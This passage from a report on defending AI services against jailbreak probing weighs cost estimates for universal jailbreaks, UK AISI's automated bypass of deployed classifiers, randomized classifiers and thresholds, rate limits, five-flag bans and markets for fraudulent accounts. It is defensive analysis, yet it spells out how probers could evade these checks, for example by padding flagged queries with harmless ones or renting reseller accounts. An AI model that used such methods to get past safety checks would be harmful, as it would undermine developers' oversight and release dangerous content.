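| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the upper and lower halves of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows how much expertise helps. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's knowledge would usually need only one or two combinations, so the cost of random search overstates the cost for an expert.

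The dollar figures depend on how the attacker tests combinations. In the main estimate, the attacker first tries each combination on eight questions and fully tests only the promising ones. An attacker who fully tested every combination would pay about six times as much for Grok 4.5 and eight times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro, taking the median across types of harm. The figures also depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts Grok's weakest area at $24, while the lowest figure for Grok in the report's detailed cost model is $102. That model corrects for near-duplicates among the successful combinations and includes the queries needed to confirm that a method works reliably.

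Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists, but their calculation only puts a lower limit on the average cost. It uses the same rule as for the Fable 5 bounty. Since none of the 1,000 combinations worked, at most about 0.3% of such combinations are likely to work. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would still be lucky enough to succeed before spending $1,500.

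This limit also depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the safeguard. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 limit in biology, where random search also found nothing. Testing ten times as many combinations and still finding nothing would have raised the limit about tenfold for the same safeguard. Two vendors' limits may therefore differ only because one vendor paid for more testing.

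The estimates cover the price of queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing the programs that combine them. The most important omission for this report is that Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies. They say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models but would have cost too much to run across the whole test. The estimates therefore apply to attackers who try ready-made methods rather than those who probe.

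### When hours, queries and dollars disagree

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated test had succeeded against two deployed systems using only information about whether each query was blocked. The test took 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's system, and took 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. It used accounts that were exempt from bans.

OpenAI's system took more queries to bypass, but Anthropic's cost more to bypass because each query was nearly twice as expensive. The two systems' answers also differed in detail, so neither comparison is exact. Still, the reversal shows that the dollar cost of a bypass partly reflects what the developer charges, so a company could raise that figure just by raising its prices.

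The difference is even larger when compared with human effort. In the 2025 challenge, people spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers for one complete success. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time would cost more than $185,000, while the automated test cost $330 in query fees. But those fees exclude the work of building the software. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Four weeks of that researcher's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $16,000, or about fifty times the fees. Once the software works, that development time isn't needed again for the next attack.

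The $330 figure is consistent with the $14,200 limit for Fable 5 because UK AISI used an adaptive attack on an earlier model's safeguards, while FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with non-adaptive attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences against UK AISI's method, so repeating its test would probably cost more today.

A developer who is mainly worried about amateurs can learn a good deal from hours of unaided human effort, but those hours are a poor guide to an attacker with working software. Red teamers on Anthropic's production system sent about 114 queries an hour, so 660,000 queries would take them about 5,800 hours. A program that sends one query a second would finish in less than eight days. The number of queries is the same in both cases, and it is the only one of the three measures that the developer can count directly during an attack.

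## Choosing what to randomize

Probing is easiest when a safeguard always treats the same query the same way. Searching for a threshold by repeatedly halving a range works only if replies are consistent, and a group that takes harmless trips to test an airport profile relies on the profile staying the same. A developer can remove this advantage by randomizing some of the safeguard's behaviour.

The service could pick queries at random for an extra inspection, as airports do with passengers. It could instead pick at random which classifier judges a query, or how high the threshold is. It could also randomize only the reply, so that users sometimes get a refusal even though the classifiers found nothing wrong. Random inspections take computing time, choosing classifiers at random changes which mistakes the service makes, and randomizing replies deliberately adds mistakes.

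### A game with two targets

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two storerooms each night. A thief gains $3,000 from storeroom A or $1,000 from storeroom B if the guard is at the other one, and nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always watches A, the thief takes $1,000 from B every time. If the guard tosses a coin, the thief goes to A and gains $1,500 on average. The guard does best by watching A with the probability p that makes the two storerooms equally attractive:

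3,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p, so p = 75%

The thief then gains only $750 on average from either one.

Game theorists call this a security game. The defender commits to odds, and the attacker observes them and chooses the best target. The guard could post the odds on the door, because the calculation assumes that the thief knows them. Only each night's draw has to stay secret. A thief who knew where the guard was every night would go to the other storeroom and gain $1,500 on average.

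Committing openly can even help a defender when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) gives an example in which the defender gets a payoff of 2 if both sides choose at the same time. The defender gets 3 by committing first to a particular action, and 3.5 by committing first to a coin toss between two actions.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

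The police at Los Angeles International Airport used to open each road checkpoint on alternate days, so anyone who watched for a few days could predict where they would be. In August 2007 the police began scheduling checkpoints with ARMOR, a program that Pita and colleagues had built around security games, and in November they started using it for dog patrols in the terminals.

ARMOR solves a larger version of the storeroom problem. In the largest game, the police had 784 ways to assign dog teams to seven terminals. They faced four types of attacker, each of whom could attack one terminal or stay away. Airport safety experts helped estimate how good or bad each outcome would be. ARMOR uses these estimates to calculate the best odds for each assignment, then draws a schedule at random according to those odds. People are bad at randomizing by hand because they fall into patterns. Officers can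 override the schedule if they have intelligence about a particular road, but the program warns them when an override departs too far from the odds.

In simulations, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six that went to each terminal with equal probability. The simulations scored both methods with the same estimates ARMOR used to choose its odds, so the size of its advantage depends on the experts' judgment. At the real airport, police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring in weapons by car. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later review by the group behind ARMOR, reports that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the random schedule caused either result, and attacks are too rare to use as a measure.

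The US air marshals adopted a similar scheduler in 2009, and the Coast Guard uses one for patrols in several ports, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that researchers have published little on random strategies for physical security in recent years.

### Attackers who have watched only for a while

Someone who drives past an airport's entrances on 20 days has only 20 observations from which to estimate the odds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) therefore questions whether defenders should always assume that attackers know those odds.

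*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, studied what a defender could gain by knowing how long the attacker had watched. In one example, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99, and the defender can guard only one at a time. Against an attacker who has watched once, the defender loses at least 0.497 on average. Against one who has watched twice, the defender can reduce the loss to 0.469 by guarding the more valuable target about 61% of the time. This works because the attacker will often have seen each target guarded once, conclude that both are equally likely to be guarded, and attack the more valuable one, which is guarded more often.

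This advantage disappears if the defender misjudges what the attacker knows. Guarding the first target 61% of the time leads to a loss of 0.60 if the attacker has learned the true odds. An and colleagues warn that such a strategy could seriously backfire.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) proved in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* that a defender usually gives up little by assuming that the attacker knows the odds. With a single guard who can cover one target, and payoffs between −1 and 1, the defender gives up at most about 0.45 if the attacker has made 100 observations, and at most 0.06 after 10,000.

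The proof covers only zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. An AI service doesn't quite fit, because refusing an honest customer hurts the developer without helping the attacker. But an attacker whose program sends one query a second can make 10,000 observations in less than three hours, so a developer should choose odds that would still work if everyone knew them.

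### Rotating checkpoints in India

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how people learn an enforcement pattern. It describes a field experiment on drunk driving at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints only at the best place and 72 to rotate among all three on random days. The other 76 received no checkpoint programme.

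The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. The police impounded the vehicles of drivers they caught drunk, and a court usually fined them about $50. Such checks had been extremely rare in the area before.

During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 35% in areas with rotating checkpoints and by about 8% in areas with fixed ones, though the smaller drop could be chance. Night-time deaths fell by 36% with rotating checkpoints and about 22% with fixed ones, but there were too few deaths to establish either effect firmly or to tell the two apart. The paper's abstract attributes a 17% drop in accidents and a 25% drop in deaths to rotating checkpoints, but its text shows that these are averages for all stations with checkpoints, rotating or fixed.

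Drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The police caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers per night there with each week of the campaign, compared with an overall average of about 1.3. At rotating checkpoints the number hardly changed. In a final round of checks, the police went to the second-best place in every area. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas with earlier rotating checkpoints than in areas with no earlier checkpoints. In areas where all the earlier checks had been at the best place, they caught 32% fewer, though this could be chance. Some drivers may have inferred from a checkpoint on one road that other roads were risky too.

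Spreading checkpoints out isn't always the best plan, however. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of drivers' learning to these results and used it to simulate other campaigns with 20 checkpoints each:

| What drivers believe at the start | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Rajasthan's drivers believed, with no experience of such campaigns | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
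| The true odds and length, from long experience | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

Knowing the odds doesn't help drivers in the second case. The police still hold 10% of the checkpoints on the other two roads, since drivers would otherwise know those roads were safe. A small risk is enough because drivers in the model dislike meeting a checkpoint far more than they enjoy driving drunk, although the data give only a rough estimate of how much more.

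Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread quickly from driver to driver. AI developers can't assume that news of a bypass will spread slowly, because a single online post can reach every prober.

### Surprise inspections in Chile

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied fish sellers in Chile who could learn both when inspectors would come and what the inspectors would overlook. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. The sellers travel in groups between street markets, visiting each on set days. In September 2015 the national fisheries agency inspected 83 of the 106 groups in the study. The researchers randomly assigned 39 groups a predictable inspection schedule, such as the same days and hour every week, and 44 an unpredictable one. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and was fined $200, about two weeks'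 earnings. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake on about 900 visits.

Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though that difference could be due to chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points, and the difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Sellers were also more likely to offer hake at markets where they had not met an inspector than at markets where they had. That comparison is weaker evidence because the agency chose which of a group's markets to visit.

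Sellers also learned how to pass an inspection. Inspectors were lenient about frozen hake, which might have come from a legal catch in August, so some sellers put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen. Others hid their hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas did one or the other.

Sellers can still learn this way from surprise visits, because they see what the inspectors check. Sales fell by 7 points among groups that had two visits a week and by 16 points among those that had one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think the sellers with more visits learned faster, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

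Random inspection therefore hides when inspectors will check but not what they will overlook. A prober who looks for wording that a classifier misses is searching for the same kind of weakness.

### Adding false replies

A service could make its blind spots harder to find by giving unreliable replies. Suppose it flips each yes-or-no reply with probability δ, so that it refuses some queries the classifiers would allow and answers some they would block. Each reply then carries at most 1 − h(δ) bits, where h(δ) is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability δ. The minimum number of queries rises by a factor of

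1 / (1 − h(δ))

| Replies flipped | Most bits per reply | Increase in the minimum | Minimum queries for 200 unknown bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | 200 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 1.9 times | about 380 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 5.3 times | about 1,060 |

A prober can also filter out the noise by repeating a query and taking the majority reply. If the service flips 10% of replies independently, the majority of five is right 99% of the time.

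Flipping replies in both directions would be dangerous for an AI service. At a 10% flip rate, the service would answer one in ten of the harmful queries its classifiers caught. An attacker could then get prohibited content in ten attempts on average, without learning anything about the boundary.

The service could instead flip replies only from answers to refusals. It would then never release a harmful answer by chance, but the prober could be certain that any answered query was allowed. Flipping 10% of allowed queries this way raises the minimum by a factor of only 1.3, and flipping 25% raises it by a factor of 1.8. If the cost of UK AISI's automated test against Anthropic's system rose in the same proportion, the 10% flip would increase it from about $330 to $430. The service would also refuse one legitimate query in ten, about 200 times the share of all queries that Anthropic's production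 cascade refused.

A developer can reduce this harm by randomizing only close to the boundary, where a prober sends most queries and honest users send few. If 1% of legitimate queries fall in this zone, refusing a tenth of them adds 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate. That still triples the rate for a service that starts at 0.05%.

### Random classifiers and thresholds

Choosing the classifier at random can help without adding deliberate errors. Suppose a developer has two classifiers that never miss the same attack but can run only one on each query, and the attacker knows the blind spots of both. If the developer always uses the same classifier, the attacker gets through on the first attempt. If the developer chooses by coin toss, the first attempt succeeds only half the time. With 20 classifiers that all have different blind spots, an attack designed for one has a 5% chance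 of being checked by that one.

This is the storeroom game with classifiers in place of guards' positions, and it is the theoretical case for randomizing classifiers. The case depends on the attacker having to choose an input before the draw and getting only one attempt. It also depends on the classifiers having different blind spots, because an attack that all 20 miss gets through whichever one the service picks.

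In the two-classifier example, running both classifiers on every query and refusing if either flags it would block all the attacks. Choosing one at random is therefore useful mainly to a developer who lacks the computing capacity to run both or can't accept the additional false positives. The false-positive rate of random choice is only the average of the two classifiers' rates.

Retries remove most of the benefit, as they do with random extra checks. If the service makes a fresh draw for every query and an attack passes 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

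1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 40% after 10 attempts, 64% after 20 and 95% after about 60. Language models' own refusals have the same weakness. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on a later one. A service could prevent some of this by storing the refusal and repeating it when someone asks the same question again.

A random threshold can be worse than a fixed one. In the earlier example, the system refuses a query if its weighted score reaches 2. Suppose the threshold is instead drawn uniformly at random between 1.8 and 2.2 for each query. A harmful request scoring 2.19 would never pass the fixed threshold, but it passes the random one about once in 40 attempts. Honest users who send each query once face an average threshold of 2, while an attacker who keeps trying effectively faces a threshold of 2.2.

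The random threshold also gives the prober more information. The fixed threshold always refuses both a request that scores 2.05 and one that scores 2.19, so the prober can't tell which is closer to passing. With the random threshold, the first passes 37.5% of the time and the second 2.5%. By repeating each request, the prober can see which wording passes more often and improve it step by step, much as if the service displayed the score.

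A developer can avoid both problems by letting the threshold vary only between 1.8 and 2. The safeguard is then sometimes stricter than the fixed threshold but never more lenient. But an attacker who retries will eventually face a threshold close to 2, so the protection against persistent attackers hardly improves. Honest users with borderline questions also get more refusals.

### How often to redraw

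A service can make retries less useful by keeping each draw for longer. Suppose again that it has 20 classifiers with different blind spots, and that an attacker has an input that passes one of them:

| The service draws a new classifier for each | What the attacker needs on average | What the attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 20 queries | Resending the same input is enough |
| Account | 20 accounts | The safeguard stays the same within each account, so a prober can study it there |
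| Day | 20 days | What one person learns works for everyone until the next draw |

When the system draws once per account, a published bypass works on only about one account in 20, so other people can't simply copy it. The averages don't show this benefit. The protection against a determined prober depends on how hard new accounts are to get. Drawing once per account also makes the service less consistent for honest customers. Two colleagues may get different verdicts on the same question, and the one who gets a refusal can't fix it by trying again. A company that tests its software on one account may find that the software behaves differently on another.

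Drawing a classifier once a day treats all customers alike on any given day, but unlike scheduled retraining, it reuses old classifiers. A fixed pool of 20 therefore stops protecting the service once an attacker has found a bypass for each classifier, because the attacker can try all 20 bypasses every morning and one will work.

The service could also tie the draw to the text of the query, so that an identical query always gets the same verdict. This stops attackers from getting a new draw by resending a query, but changing a word still produces one unless the service recognizes the reworded query as the same request.

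### When a failed attempt costs something

How well any of these methods works depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure costs the attacker c, the average cost of the failures before one success is

c × (1 − p) / p

When p is 5%, the attacker fails 19 times on average for each success. Those failures cost 19 cents in total at one cent each, or $3,800 at $200 each, like the fine in Chile. Randomization determines how often the attacker fails, but without a penalty those failures cost almost nothing.

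The cost of observing the defence has a similar effect. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, An, Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who pays for each observation and stops when another is no longer worth the price. They proved that the attacker always makes fewer than M/λ observations, where M is the largest difference between the attacker's payoffs for success and failure at any target, and λ is the cost of one observation. If M is $10,000 and each observation costs $100, the attacker makes fewer than 100 observations. If each costs one cent, the limit rises to a million, which is more than the 660,000 queries that UK AISI's test needed.

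The drivers in Rajasthan risked losing their vehicles and paying a fine, and the fish sellers in Chile risked two weeks' earnings. Neither group could try hundreds of times to see what would happen, as a prober can who loses almost nothing when a query is refused. A program that sends one query a second is nearly certain to succeed within about a minute, even if each query has a 95% chance of being randomly refused. If the first refusal closed the account and the attacker couldn't get another account, the same randomization would limit the chance of success to 5%.

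## Setting rate limits and bans

A search that needs 660,000 queries, as UK AISI's automated test did against Anthropic's safeguard, takes one account 660 days if the service allows 1,000 queries a day. By then the developer would probably have replaced the safeguard. A hundred accounts would finish in under a week. In general:

days needed = queries / (accounts × daily limit)

With 20,000 accounts, each would send only 33 queries, so the limit wouldn't slow the search. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how many accounts an attacker can get and how long each one lasts.

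A limit of 100 queries a day would make the search take ten times as long, but it would also stop a programmer whose software sends thousands of requests a day. A limit on flagged queries disrupts honest users much less. Suppose the service suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten flags, and its classifiers flag half of a prober's queries. The prober then gets about 20 queries per account per day, so a hundred accounts need 330 days instead of a week. Someone who sends 1,000 queries a day with a flag rate of 0.05% gets a flag every other day and will almost never reach ten in one day. But a biologist with a flag rate of 2% would have to stop for the day after about 500 queries.

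### What to count

A developer can apply the same limit to accounts, payment methods, network addresses or the service as a whole.

| The limit applies to each | What a prober needs to get around it | Honest users it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Account | More accounts | Heavy users |
| Payment method | More cards, or accounts that need no payment | Companies that pay for many employees with one card |
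| Network address | More addresses | Everyone on a shared network, such as a university's |
| Whole service | More time | All customers, once the service reaches the limit |

Per-account limits are the easiest to get around. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots into a programming interface for other software. The projects reached AI services by 1,588 routes, 304 of which could choose or rotate among several accounts. People who run this software want free usage and are not necessarily probing, but probers can combine the allowances of several accounts in the same way. Of the 62 services with published terms, 35 restrict the use of several accounts or repeated claims to free allowances. These rules have little effect unless the service can tell that the accounts are connected.

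A shared payment method is one way to tell that several accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic found that accounts it traced to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the same payment methods, so a limit per payment method would have treated them as one customer. That limit would not have covered free accounts or accounts opened with different stolen cards.

Network addresses are cheap. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) put the price of access to 15,000 to 30,000 addresses at $250 a month, or one to two cents each. Some attackers use far fewer. Okta, which sells login software, found that over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service came from 251 addresses over three years. That is about 420 attempts per address, and even a generous limit would have stopped most of them. But Okta notes that attackers can route traffic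 through ordinary home connections, which a service can't safely block.

### What password guessing shows

Websites have a similar problem with people who guess passwords. *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested the login limits of 182 popular US sites on accounts the researchers had created themselves. On 131 sites (72%) they could keep guessing, though on some they had to slow down or change their network address. All 131 allowed at least 84 guesses a day, and 48% of them allowed more than 10,800, or one every eight seconds. On 19 sites, changing the address was enough to remove the limit. Smaller sites seem to do worse. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* found that about 25–30% of some 18,000 sites limited login attempts at all.

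A limit of 84 guesses a day may be strict or lax, depending on how many guesses the attacker needs. Lu and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew a victim's password from another site and some personal details could guess 73% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 attempts. The limit would stretch those attempts over little more than a day, and a site that followed the US standards agency's guideline, which permits up to 100 failures in a row, would have allowed all of them. But a search that needs 660,000 queries would take one account more than 21 years at 84 a day. A developer should therefore base the limit on the fewest queries an attack could plausibly need, and revise it whenever red teamers find a faster method.

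A website can also count failed password guesses per account, no matter who makes them. In an AI service, all customers share the safeguard being probed, so the only comparable counter covers the whole service. But counting per account can also lock out the rightful owner. Lu and colleagues found that this happened at 28 of the 51 sites that enforced limits, so anybody could shut a user out of those sites by guessing wrong on purpose.

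A cap on flags for the whole AI service would allow the same trick on a much larger scale, but the total is still useful as an alarm. Suppose a service receives ten million queries a day and normally flags 5,000. A prober who sends 100,000 queries a day and gets half of them flagged raises the daily total to 55,000, which is hard to overlook. If the prober spreads the same search over 100 days, the daily total rises only to 8,300, and a news event or a new product might cause a similar increase.

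### A ban after five flags

Rate limits only delay a prober, whereas a ban also takes away the account. Suppose a service closes an account at its fifth flag, and half of a prober's queries draw one. Each account then lasts ten queries on average, so a search of 660,000 queries uses up 66,000 accounts:

accounts needed = queries × flagged share / flags per ban

| Share of the prober's queries flagged | Accounts needed if five flags bring a ban | Accounts needed if 20 flags bring a ban |
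|---|---|---|
| 90% | 118,800 | 29,700 |
| 50% | 66,000 | 16,500 |
| 10% | 13,200 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 1,320 | 330 |

The formula assumes that flags never expire and that the prober can continue on a new account where the old one left off. It also treats the number of queries as fixed, although a prober facing bans has reason to choose different queries. In the earlier example with 200 unknown bits, a prober who gets half of the queries flagged needs at least 200 queries and collects 100 flags. One who stays on the safer side of the boundary, where the classifiers flag a tenth of the queries, needs at least 430 queries but collects only 43 flags. Bans push a prober toward searches that use more queries and draw fewer flags, and rate limits slow those searches, so the two measures work better together than either does alone.

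The formula's most fragile assumption is that the ban takes effect at once. If staff or slower software must confirm each ban, the prober can use the account's full daily allowance in the meantime:

| Time between the fifth flag and the ban | Accounts needed with a limit of 1,000 queries a day | Accounts needed with a limit of 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| One day | about 650 | 6,000 |
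| One week | about 94 | about 930 |
| 30 days | 22 | about 220 |

If the daily limit is 1,000 queries, delaying the ban by a day removes 99% of the rule's effect. A developer that needs time to review bans can avoid most of this loss by sharply limiting or suspending the account at its fifth flag and deciding about the ban later.

### Honest users who reach five flags

If an honest user's queries each have an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, 1,000 queries will produce 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of five or more is about one in 5,800. A biologist whose work triggers flags on 2% of queries can expect 20 flags in 1,000 queries and has a more than 99.99% chance of reaching five, typically after about 250 queries.

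Because of such specialists, a rule that looks accurate for the typical user can ban mostly honest customers. Suppose ten million customers each send 1,000 queries, 10,000 of them are biologists who have 2% of their queries flagged, and probers hold another 1,000 accounts. The rule bans nearly all the biologists, about 1,700 other honest customers and all 1,000 probers' accounts, so only 8% of the banned accounts belong to probers.

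The figure of one in 5,800 also depends heavily on flags being independent. Suppose an ordinary user's flags come in bursts of five, as they might when a novelist spends an evening on a poisoning scene. With the same overall flag rate, the chance of a ban within 1,000 queries rises more than 500-fold, to about 9.5%. The service could count at most one flag per conversation, which would protect the novelist and make little difference to a prober who starts a new conversation for each query. Counting at most one flag per day would be a mistake, because each account would last until the fifth day, and a prober who sent 1,000 queries a day would need only about 165 accounts for the whole search.

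Flags also have to expire, because an ordinary user who sends 10,000 queries over a few years has a 56% chance of collecting five flags, even if the flags are independent.

To keep the biologist's risk of a ban below 1%, a developer would have to allow 31 flags per 1,000 queries and ban at the 32nd. A prober who gets half of their queries flagged would still use up about 10,300 accounts under this rule. But a prober could look like the biologist by adding harmless queries until only 2% of the total drew flags. Making 330,000 flagged queries at that rate would take 16.5 million queries in all, 25 times as many as before. These would cost about $8,250 at UK AISI's price per query. The rate limit would be the main obstacle for this prober, because a hundred accounts sending 1,000 queries a day each would need 165 days.

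Bans can also cut off a whole company for what strangers do. If a restaurant chain's chatbot sends every customer's question to the model through one account, the chain could lose access after five flagged questions. Hou and colleagues mention one example of such misuse, a project that turned the Chipotle restaurant chain's chatbot into a tool for writing software. A chain could label each customer's queries separately so that the model's developer can block one customer without closing the chain's account.

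### The price of an account

A ban rule costs the attacker whatever it takes to replace the accounts:

cost = queries × (fee per query + account price × flagged share / flags per ban)

The phone check is the part of an account whose price is easiest to measure. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* explains that a new Claude user has to enter a code texted to a number from a supported country. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell the use of a number for one such message. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has tracked their prices for more than 500 platforms since 2024, and COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among those platforms.

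Prices vary widely by country. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. These averages cover many platforms, so the price for a particular AI service may differ.

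| Price per account | Cost of 66,000 accounts | Cost of 1,320 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK text message) | $6,600 | $132 |
| $0.26 (US text message) | about $17,200 | about $340 |
| $4.93 (Japanese text message) | about $325,000 | about $6,500 |

At the US price, the five-flag rule raises the cost of UK AISI's test from $330 to about $17,500. If the classifiers flag only 1% of the queries, the rule roughly doubles the cost, to $670. An attacker can usually choose the country, so if a service accepts phone numbers from both Britain and Japan, the attacker can pay the lower British price.

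An account probably costs an attacker more than a text message. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor, though over 90% did with another. An attacker may also need an email address, a network address, a payment card and software to manage them all. But some new accounts come with free credit. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that sellers register accounts in bulk to collect $5 of credit on each. Ten queries in UK AISI's test cost half a cent, so a developer that gives away such credit may be paying for attackers' probing.

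Google's experience shows that a developer can influence these prices. Thomas and colleagues tracked 14 merchants of phone-verified Google accounts and bought 2,217 accounts from them for $85 to $500 per thousand. Accounts that needed no phone number cost about $5 to $8 per thousand at two other email providers. During the study, the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% as sellers found a large supply of cheap internet phone numbers. Google then blocked some of those numbers and restricted others to one account each, and the price rose by roughly half, back to its former level.

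The merchants adapted. When Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used the carrier that accounted for 80% of the earlier purchases, and some used internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before. Google's measures also affected honest people. Google restricted numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, although more than 90% of users on the most heavily abused carriers were legitimate.

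### Networks that replace banned accounts

Attackers have already assembled roughly as many accounts as these calculations require. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

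The companies used resellers, who buy or register accounts and sell access to them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaigns' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

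These campaigns are only partly comparable to probing. Anthropic notes that a single query from them could look harmless, so the ordinary safety classifiers were unlikely to flag it. The accounts sent an average of about 670 queries each, and Moonshot's must have sent thousands each, since it obtained 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. A prober's queries resemble prohibited requests and are therefore flagged more often. If each account were banned after five flags and half of the queries were flagged, a prober with 24,000 accounts could send about 240,000 queries, little more than a third of what UK AISI's test needed. If the classifiers flagged only a tenth, the prober could send 1.2 million.

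Qian disagrees with how Anthropic and the White House have described the resellers. She says they serve a broad market of Chinese developers, students and hobbyists who can't buy access directly, and that the AI companies are only some of their customers. The resellers usually charge 70–90% less than the official price. By her account, the market doesn't depend on any one customer, and sellers can replace a banned operation within hours. If she is right, a prober can rent a small share of an existing network instead of building one.

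Renting has disadvantages for a prober, however. Under a five-flag rule, a search that drew 330,000 flags would get 66,000 of the reseller's accounts banned, so the reseller would have good reason to cut that customer off. That is more than three times the number of accounts in the largest network Anthropic described. Qian also cites an audit of 17 such services that found widespread substitution of cheaper models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. A prober who buys from such a reseller may be studying the wrong safeguard.

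### Identity checks for sensitive work

A developer can make accounts harder to replace by asking users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that some users must show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for this when people use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. Persona, an outside firm, holds the images. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally requires a copy of a government ID and makes no exceptions when it does.

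These checks make accounts more expensive but don't stop their sale. Qian describes sellers who use forged documents or pay people in poorer countries to complete the check. As a precedent, she cites Worldcoin, which verifies people by scanning their eyes, and where verified identities sold for under $30. At $30 each, 66,000 accounts would cost about $2 million, compared with $17,200 at the price of a US text message. If the service keeps a record of whom it has banned, somebody would also have to recruit 66,000 different people. A careful prober who needed 1,320 accounts would pay about $40,000, which a well-funded group could afford.

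Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a physical device, and has not seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells passkey support, though, and fraudsters have little reason to defeat passkeys while so many services don't require them.

Requiring identification from everybody would burden many people who never ask about anything dangerous. OpenAI instead gives vetted users more access to sensitive work. Its Daybreak Blue programme, which began with a limited set of organizations, lets them use GPT-6 Astra for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that the model completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue on a test of producing working demonstrations of software vulnerabilities. Even vetted users got full help with only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

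Vetting could also solve the biologist's problem, because a developer could allow more flags before a ban, but only for people who have shown who they are and why they need the answers. This makes vetted accounts more valuable to steal, and OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts of trusted users. But an outsider who steals a vetted account can't easily replace it after a ban, so a search that uses up thousands of accounts is hardly possible with vetted ones.

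OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. This is a useful step between doing nothing and banning the account. A biologist wrongly considered higher-risk loses some answers but keeps the account. A prober on such an account faces a stricter boundary than other users, and so learns less from refusals about what an ordinary account could obtain. An input that gets past the stricter boundary would probably work on ordinary accounts too.

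### What enforcement figures measure

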